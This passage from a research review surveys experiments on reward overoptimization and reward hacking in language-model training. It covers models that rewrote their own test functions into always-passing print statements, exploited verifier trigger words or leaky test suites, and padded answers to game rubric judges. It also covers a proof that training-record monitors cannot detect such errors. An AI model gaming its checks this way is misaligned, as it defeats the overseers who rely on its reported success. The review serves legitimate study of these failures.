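The peak then moves k times as far out and becomes k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the best achievable gain.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a much smaller benefit. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those divergences, but some overoptimization remained, and most variants improved little after the third round. The best variant trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original state. Continuing from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, gave the worst results.

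### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without first training a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The policy also serves as an implicit reward model, in which an answer's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it.

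Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and varied how strongly training kept each model close to its starting point. They measured each model's true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference summaries.

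Win rates showed the same rise and fall with all three methods. When the constraint was loose, most models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, also fitted well, so the data don't show which formula is right.

A small example from the same work shows how this can happen without a separate reward model. Suppose a model can give three answers, and the training data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first answer over the second and one favouring the reverse. If the starting model gave these two answers equal probability, any model that keeps them equally likely satisfies the training objective. Each could have a probability of one half, or both could be very rare while the model nearly always gives the third answer, which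 nobody has rated. Real preference data cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability to unrated ones.

The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. This can be reconciled with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made little difference, because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models' implicit rewards correlated more closely with answer length, which suggests that these models relied more on a crude feature of the data.

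*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also used separate models for the training signal and the true reward. The policies wrote stories, and a judge model repeatedly compared new pairs of them to supply the training signal for DPO. The true reward came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for.

Larger policies tended to peak earlier when trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the 8-billion policy around step 130, although the 8-billion policy had the highest peak. With a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict, larger policies simply did better. A larger policy may therefore exploit some judges sooner,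 but Raychev and colleagues did not establish why results differed between the two kinds of judge, which differed in training method as well as in their use of reasoning.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also poorly predicted how well it worked as a reward. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, but policies trained against the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

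Some of the apparent gain in true reward, as measured by the gold judge, may come from exploiting preferences that the judge and the gold judge share. In one of the successful verdict-only runs, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line. When a different model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it favoured the verdict-only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

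### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the policy may reach.

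The argument treats optimization as picking the best of m random answers. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best answer is about σ√(2 log m) above average. A budget of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of eᴷ answers, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit, and the lower of the two applies. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of these are relevant to any one prompt, so the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

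If p is 0.01, 30,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats and a gain of at most 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons support 8.7 nats and 4.2σ, which raises the maximum gain by only about 17%.

This implies that optimization should stop at a budget K that grows in step with log(pM). A tighter budget wastes some of the data, and a looser one adds risk with little prospect of further gain. For best-of-n, a tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about ten times as many samples. But developers don't know p, and the theory fixes the limits only up to a constant factor, so they still have to check the true reward to find the initial stopping point. They can then use the rule to decide how far to move it when the data grow.

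To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, and used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward reached with each proxy followed √log M with an R² of 97% to 99%, so the formula accounted for nearly all the variation between data sizes. When they added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, R² was about 95% to 96%.

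These fits support the formula for the height of the peak more than the stopping rule. Aouad and colleagues located each peak from the gold model's scores and did not test whether log(pM) would have predicted its position. Each fit also uses only ten data sizes, and for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root.

The theory also does not explain why the true reward falls. The proofs that the gain is achievable use an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. Raising that score cannot lower the true reward on average, so over-optimizing it would produce a plateau. A decline requires a learned reward model that departs from this ideal, for example by being overconfident about unfamiliar answers.

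### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two judges of different quality in otherwise identical training. The task was to answer medical questions, each with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. The judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

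They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each judge and tested it on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. But it had already reached 0.319 at step 350, so its later scores look more like a plateau. Each curve comes from a single training run, so small differences between checkpoints may be noise.

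The weak judge's errors reduced the benefit of training but did not cancel it. At its last checkpoint, the weak-judge policy was better than the starting model but 0.039 points below the strong-judge policy, which is the closest available to a clean baseline.

The panel's verdicts show that exploitation grew under the weak judge. Of the criteria this judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Under the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak judge showed nearly the same increase as the 7-billion one, although the larger policies' answers satisfied the panel more often. In this setting, as in Gao and colleagues', larger policies did not exploit the reward noticeably more.

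A better judge could not correct flaws in the rubrics. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Answers grew to nearly three times their original length under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Whether the true reward rose or fell therefore depends on which judgment reflects what the designers wanted.

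### What a fall in true reward measures

All of these curves measure competence on the trained task, not general competence, because they score answers to the kind of prompt used in training (general instructions, summaries, stories or medical questions). A fall therefore shows only that the model's answers got worse on that task.

Gao and colleagues' prompts come closest to a general test because they cover many kinds of language task. But a lower score on them does not necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability. The policy had not changed, for example, when the reward model scored the tornado answer above "A sponge".

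Mahmoud and colleagues ran what amounts to a prompting test on a policy that training did change. They gave the weak-judge policy the rubric in its instructions. With the rubric, its score from the panel was 0.75 before training and 0.82 at step 450. Without it, the score peaked at 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. The policy could therefore still satisfy the criteria when asked, despite the late decline. The test is weaker evidence about medical knowledge, because many criteria state the facts that an answer should contain.

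The lower factual correctness under the strong judge may have a similar explanation. As answers to a given prompt met more of the criteria for including content, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false barely changed. The model may have been making more claims without becoming less knowledgeable.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments give some reason to suspect more lasting damage. When they continued training an overoptimized policy with new reward models, it did not recover, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy still produces, so a policy that keeps giving similar answers has little to learn from. This would make the bad behaviour hard to undo with the same kind of training, but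 it would not show that the underlying abilities were gone. Wolf and colleagues did not test whether prompting or training on example answers could restore those abilities.

These experiments also show no sign that the damage limited the policies' ability to exploit the proxy reward. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the proxy reward kept rising after the true reward had started to fall. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, long after the HealthBench score had peaked.

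## Experiments with faulty automatic checkers

A verifier usually gives a reward of 0 or 1, which makes its mistakes easy to count. Researchers can also add mistakes to a correct verifier and compare a model trained with it to one trained with the original. In these experiments, the outcome depends partly on how often the verifier is wrong, but more on whether the model can learn to produce the answers that the verifier wrongly accepts.

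### Random errors and the speed of learning

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. Youden's J is the difference between them:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If J is 0, correct and wrong answers pass equally often, and if J is negative, wrong answers pass more often.

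Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict how fast a model learns under GRPO. They assume that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Correct answers then earn an average reward equal to the TPR, and wrong answers earn the FPR. GRPO subtracts the same group average from both, which leaves a gap of J, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of correct answers c grows at a rate proportional to

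(J/σ) × c²(1 − c)²

The last part of the formula makes learning slow when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds, and if the model never succeeds, training has no successful attempts to reinforce.

Suppose a test suite passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. If half of the model's programs are correct, J/σ is 1.41, compared with 2.00 for a perfect verifier, so learning is about 70% as fast. If only a tenth are correct, J/σ is 1.58, compared with 3.33, and learning is about 47% as fast. Learning speed is only roughly proportional to J because the test suite's errors also change σ.

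The formula implies that accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as long as J is positive, and that errors only slow the rise. If J is zero, accuracy doesn't change on average, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. With a KL penalty, the model should instead settle where the reward's push balances the penalty, with a lower final accuracy when J is lower.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems without a KL penalty, and flipped the test results at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

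| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. All the models trained with errors and a positive J finished above the starting model but below the clean baseline. Their accuracy rose throughout the two passes over the training problems, so they might have caught up with more training, but the experiment ended too early to tell.

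False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J, which the formula may explain. If a model solves one problem in eight, rewards vary much more when the checker accepts 70% of wrong programs than when it rejects 70% of correct ones. The larger σ makes the learning signal less than half as strong, although this calculation doesn't account for the small groups of answers used in real training.

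### The limits of tolerance

Some models learn well despite many random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, giving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although this theory predicts that a J of 0.4 would only slow learning. The theory also doesn't predict that some models improve with random rewards, as they do.

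Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. For each problem, they reversed the test results for all of the model's answers with a set probability. Average scores stayed within 1 point of the baseline without reversals at reversal rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval at the 20% rate that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

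Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the model takes a step in the wrong direction a fraction p of the time and in the right direction otherwise. The average step is 1 − 2p times the step with correct rewards, so when p is 20%, it is still 60% as large.

Errors on individual answers did more damage than errors on whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verifier's verdicts on 10% of individual answers, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. It fell only to 0.891 when they reversed the verdicts for 10% of whole groups. These results come from only a few runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct. If the verifier rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If it rejects just one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65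 and the others get +0.38, so the model learns to avoid a correct program.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out over training. Real verifiers often repeat the same mistakes. In another experiment, the team replaced the test suite with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it was 0.704, far below the clean baseline but above the starting score of 0.487. The two verifiers differed in both the number and the kind of their errors, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

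The effect also depends on which model is trained. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the answers were wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

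*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied *systematic* verifier errors, which depend on some feature of the answer, such as a word or format. A model can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, so the verifier's error rate can change during training.

The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check these sums exactly, the researchers always knew the true reward. They introduced one kind of checker error at a time and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems, with four answers per problem.

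| Verifier | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct verifier | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

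Egashira and colleagues call the mildest outcome *delay*. Random errors usually caused delay, although OLMo reached only 80.0% when the verifier rejected a random half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also caused delay, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which the language detector failed to recognize as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

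The second outcome is a *plateau*, in which accuracy rises but stops short of the clean baseline. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. Rewarding the opening word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model learned to start with it and then work through the sum, usually correctly, but greater accuracy earned little extra reward.

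The third outcome is *collapse*, in which accuracy eventually falls. The model trained with "python" learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output, instead of just adding the word to its usual working. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such output was −33.0539.

This can happen even though the verifier still accepts correct sums. Suppose that, in a group of four answers, one contains fake Python code and a wrong result, and the other three work through the sum, one correctly and two incorrectly. The Python answer and the correct sum each get an advantage of +1, and the two incorrect sums get −1 each. Working through the sum therefore has an average advantage of −1/3, compared with +1 for writing fake code. If training reinforces general approaches, it will favour fake code, and the model will lose the practice that would have made its sums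 more accurate. Once every answer contains "python", all the advantages are zero, so training does nothing to restore the model's arithmetic.

The collapsed Qwen model was worse than both the clean baseline and the starting model. With 16 attempts per problem, it found a correct answer for 4% of problems, compared with 86% for the starting model. Extra attempts therefore revealed little hidden ability, but Egashira and colleagues did not test whether prompting or retraining could restore the lost ability.

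The main experiments had the same outcomes when repeated with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model, however, never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered the verifier's error and learned as if the verifier were correct.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a measure called *conditional advantage*. For a word or phrase t, it is

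C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would get from a correct verifier. C(t) is positive if answers containing the phrase tend to be better than the model's other answers, and negative if they tend to be worse.

In the group of four, a correct verifier would reward only the correct sum. That answer would get an advantage of +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58, so "python" would have a conditional advantage of −0.58. If "Certainly" appeared in the correct sum and in one incorrect sum, its conditional advantage would be the average of +1.73 and −0.58, or +0.58.

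The researchers trained OLMo separately with each of 51 three-token phrases as the trigger. Four of these phrases show the combined effect of conditional advantage and how often the starting model used the phrase.

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
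| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model kept repeating its instructions without giving an answer. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because correct work earned reward more reliably than the phrases spread. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct work and caused plateaus, even when they started out rare.

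The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of final accuracy. In one test, Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low and restricted it to accepting errors in only one direction. Fewer wrong answers passed at first, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The new rule seems to have taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

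Real verifiers can cause this kind of collapse even when nobody has planted an error in them. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that often approved generic opening phrases. After training against this judge, the model produced only the phrase "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### A real test suite with gaps

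Some repeated errors have less dramatic effects. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on 250 Python tasks from MBPP, a widely used collection with about three tests per task. One set of runs used the original tests, and the other used about 105 additional tests per task, which catch many wrong programs that the originals accept. The model, tasks and amount of training were the same, so the runs with the additional tests serve as an approximate clean baseline. Zhang specified the main analyses in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable one afterwards.

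After 400 steps, the weaker tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests led by only 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. Zhang scored both models with the stronger kind of tests, which should have favoured the model trained on them. Both models did better than the starting model.

Some of the false positives were correct programs that the additional tests wrongly rejected. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and found that about 48% were wrong programs, so the weaker tests did reward many bugs. But the share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first few steps and did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The starting model had also produced the same kinds of wrong programs. The training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the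 model to look for new ones.

The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and two replications used models of 1 and 1.3 billion parameters. A larger model, or one trained for much longer, might learn to exploit the same tests. Still, the study shows that a model can receive substantial reward for wrong programs without getting measurably worse at the task.

### Errors shared across problems

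Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for these different results. They start with the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which makes all programs that pass the tests more likely by the same factor, relative to failing programs. Suppose a model writes correct programs 20% of the time, incorrect lookup tables that pass the tests 5% of the time, and failing programs otherwise. Under the ideal policy, there are still four correct programs for every lookup table. If the factor is 100, lookup tables rise to about 19% of all answers, but accuracy also rises, to about 78%.

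Actual training updates weights that the model uses for many problems, so a reward on one problem can change its answers to others. Suppose a fraction u of problems accept the same wrong answer, and the average pass rate is V. If the problems are otherwise alike, that answer gets an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The average is

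u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

If half of all answers pass the checker, an error that passes on 10% of problems gets an average push of −0.4, while one that passes on every problem gets +0.5. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, training suppresses errors that pass on few problems and amplifies those that pass on many. As the pass rate rises during training, an error has to pass on more problems to keep spreading.

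Li and colleagues tested how the number of problems sharing a wrong answer affects training, using a very small network of about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the share averaged 16% after training, though it ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. The difference was much larger with standard GRPO, and the share rose by about 66 percentage points when the same wrong answer worked on every problem. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

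They also compared two ways of repairing a verifier. Both removed the same number of accepted wrong answers, so counting the verifier's mistakes would not have shown which was better. Removing an error that worked on every problem gave 98.7% accuracy, while removing errors specific to single problems gave 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points.

This could explain why Zhang's test suite did little harm. Its gaps were specific to individual tasks, whereas "python" worked on every sum. But Li and colleagues have not tested it on the models from earlier studies. The theory predicts that narrow errors become rarer, but Zhang found that the share of false positives stayed flat in the main experiment. An error that works everywhere also doesn't always spread. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the phrase "let me verify" earned a reward on every problem, but the model stopped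 using it.

### A verifier that the model could rewrite

The most widely usable exploit is to change the verifier itself. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice website. The models could overwrite the function that tested their programs, although the instructions never suggested this. In five runs of each model, training went through the same three phases.

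During roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but rarely earned the full reward, because the new tests still checked for particular results and the models' programs failed those checks. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems but rarely succeeded. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

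By the end of training, Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion parameters, cheated in 99.9% of its answers when it had access to the tests. When Wu and Tang evaluated it without that access, it solved 1.2% of new LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for a clean baseline that had never been able to change the tests. Llama-3.2-3B cheated in 78.9% of its answers with access and solved 1.9% of the problems without it, compared with 6.8% for its clean baseline.

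Phi-4-mini could still solve 57.3% of HumanEval, a separate set of short Python problems, compared with 68.2% for the clean baseline. This suggests that some of the fall on LeetCode came from a habit of writing fake tests in place of solutions. But LeetCode problems are harder, so a general loss of programming skill could have affected them more. Retraining the model briefly on correct solutions would help separate these explanations, but Wu and Tang did not do this.

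Wu and Tang tested what caused the models to return to cheating. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer of the easier problems and still ended up cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models went back to cheating sooner. Greater task competence can therefore reduce reward hacking if it lets a model earn enough reward by solving problems honestly.

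### Whether the damage limits the hacking

The models whose task competence collapsed kept earning a high proxy reward without it, so training put no pressure on them to regain it.

Early in Wu and Tang's runs, weak programming skill limited the models' hacking. Their first fake tests contained real checks, which the models couldn't program well enough to pass. Training had not caused this weakness, and it stopped limiting the hacking once the models found an easier exploit. A loss of programming skill would not have stopped them from using that exploit.

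When an exploit requires skill, training rewards the model for keeping that skill. Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, so a model that could no longer estimate sums would have lost reward. Later updates would then have favoured the answers that still came close. Both models finished well above their starting accuracy. Damage to the skill could limit hacking in such a case only if it happened faster than training could repair it. This could occur if the learning rate were too high, or if the model stopped producing any answers that used the skill.

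A model can recover more easily when an exploit is unreliable. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, wrong answers containing "python" passed only 80% of the time. Qwen's accuracy began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps, but did not reach the clean baseline. When these wrong answers passed only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit the word. Correct answers still passed every time, so in both cases they received more reward on average than wrong ones, which kept the model learning arithmetic.

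Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive an exact condition for accuracy to fall while the proxy reward rises. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, accuracy is p(1 − q). It falls when

p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

In the earlier example of a coding model, the pass rate rose from 90% to 99% while the share of correct programs fell from 80% to 60%. The higher pass rate alone would have raised that share by about 7 points, but the shift towards lookup tables lowered it by about 27.

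Their analysis also shows how hacking can reinforce itself. As wrong answers become a larger share of those that pass, they contribute more to each update, which tends to make them even more common. Other effects of the update can outweigh this feedback, so wrong answers don't necessarily keep increasing. But for hacking to limit itself, the feedback would have to work in the opposite direction.

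A training algorithm cannot detect from its own records that a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove that if a verifier accepts certain answers, the prompts, answers and rewards look the same whether or not those answers are correct, so no monitor that uses only this information can tell the two cases apart. A person who recognizes a lookup table in a program is using outside knowledge about what counts as correct.

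*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between proxy and true reward throughout training. The models explained why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request, and a program could calculate exactly which facts mattered. One faulty verifier didn't penalize citing irrelevant facts, so the model learned to cite almost everything. Its proxy reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. The flawed reward was harmful in all ten replication runs, although the size of the loss varied.

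Another faulty verifier checked only whether the model had stated the right decision. The model almost always did, so the proxy reward reached its maximum and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal. The model's true reward ended at 0.714, and its explanations remained about as good as at the start.

These experiments mostly measure task competence, though Gupta and Joshi cite one case in which a noisy verifier also reduced general competence.

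Egashira and colleagues found that they could interrupt this process by using a correct verifier for some of the training steps. When they used it once every 10 steps, a model that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed in improving, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the rewarded word or format and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

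## Training on random or wrong rewards

A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about which answers are correct. Youden's J is then zero, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no change in accuracy on average. They found roughly no change when they trained a small Qwen model on Python problems, but other researchers got a gain of more than 20 points on a popular maths test with a different Qwen model.

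### A large gain from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model, with five different rewards. They tested the trained models on MATH-500, where the original model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | Answers that earn it | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the right answer | 29.1 points |
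| Majority vote | Those that match the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| Wrong | Those that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | Any answer, with probability one half | 21.4 points |
| Format | Those that put a final answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong rewards, or got worse. OLMo models still improved substantially with correct rewards.

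The wrong answers carry some information, because many are close to the right ones and the model has to finish its solution to match any of them. A random reward carries no information, because every answer earns the same on average. Even if most of the answers it rewards are correct, that can't explain an improvement, since most of the answers it penalizes are then correct too. The model has nothing to exploit, so any consistent change must come from the training procedure.

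### How clipping can favour existing habits

GRPO samples a batch of answers and, in this experiment, makes eight updates with it. To stop these updates from going too far, GRPO uses *clipping*. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the answer. If the answer has a positive advantage, the upward push on the token stops once this ratio exceeds 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops once the ratio falls below 0.8.

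With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while the ratio of its new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8, so the remaining pushes move the token back towards its old probability.

Shao and colleagues use two tokens to show that the pull is uneven. The downward pull applies to a token with a probability of 0.02 as soon as that probability exceeds 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, it would apply only above 1.02, which is impossible, so that token can only be pulled upward. Over many updates, likely tokens become more likely, whether or not they lead to correct answers.

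When the researchers prevented clipping, random rewards no longer produced a gain on average, although some runs still reached high scores. Two of their three methods of preventing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could itself have reduced the gain.

### A habit that helps one model and hurts another

Strengthening a model's habit raises accuracy only if answers that show the habit are more often right. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, an increase equal to nearly half of the actual gain.

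OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without. The format reward made this model worse. When Shao and colleagues instead rewarded only boxed answers that contained no Python, it scored 8.9 points higher than before training.

They also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any answer containing "python", and its score rose. Egashira and colleagues trained another Qwen model with nearly the same reward, and this ruined its arithmetic. Conditional advantage can explain the difference, because answers with code were better than average for the maths model but worse than average for the other.

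Code doesn't explain the whole effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on MATH-500 when the researchers rewarded only wrong answers that contained no Python. It also did better when they rewarded any answer that avoided obvious repetition.

### A low starting score

Some of the gain was available without any training, as these scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show.

| Treatment | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
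| Default prompt, no training | 49.4% |
| Answer forced to begin "Let's solve this using Python", no training | 64.4% |
| Prompt with meaningless "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, no training | 68.8% |
| Default prompt, random rewards | 70.8% |
| Default prompt, correct rewards | 78.5% |

With one meaningless prompt, the model scored within 2 points of its score after random-reward training, though not every such prompt helped. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single worked example in the prompt raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%. The model must therefore already have had the ability behind these gains.

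Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported scores for their starting models well below those from official or standardized tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did when tested properly. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore have been better use of the test's format.

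### Test problems in the training data

The model may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, often without having seen the question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model reproduced none of the missing text and answered 2.0% correctly. This is strong evidence of *contamination*, meaning that test problems were in the Qwen model's pretraining data.

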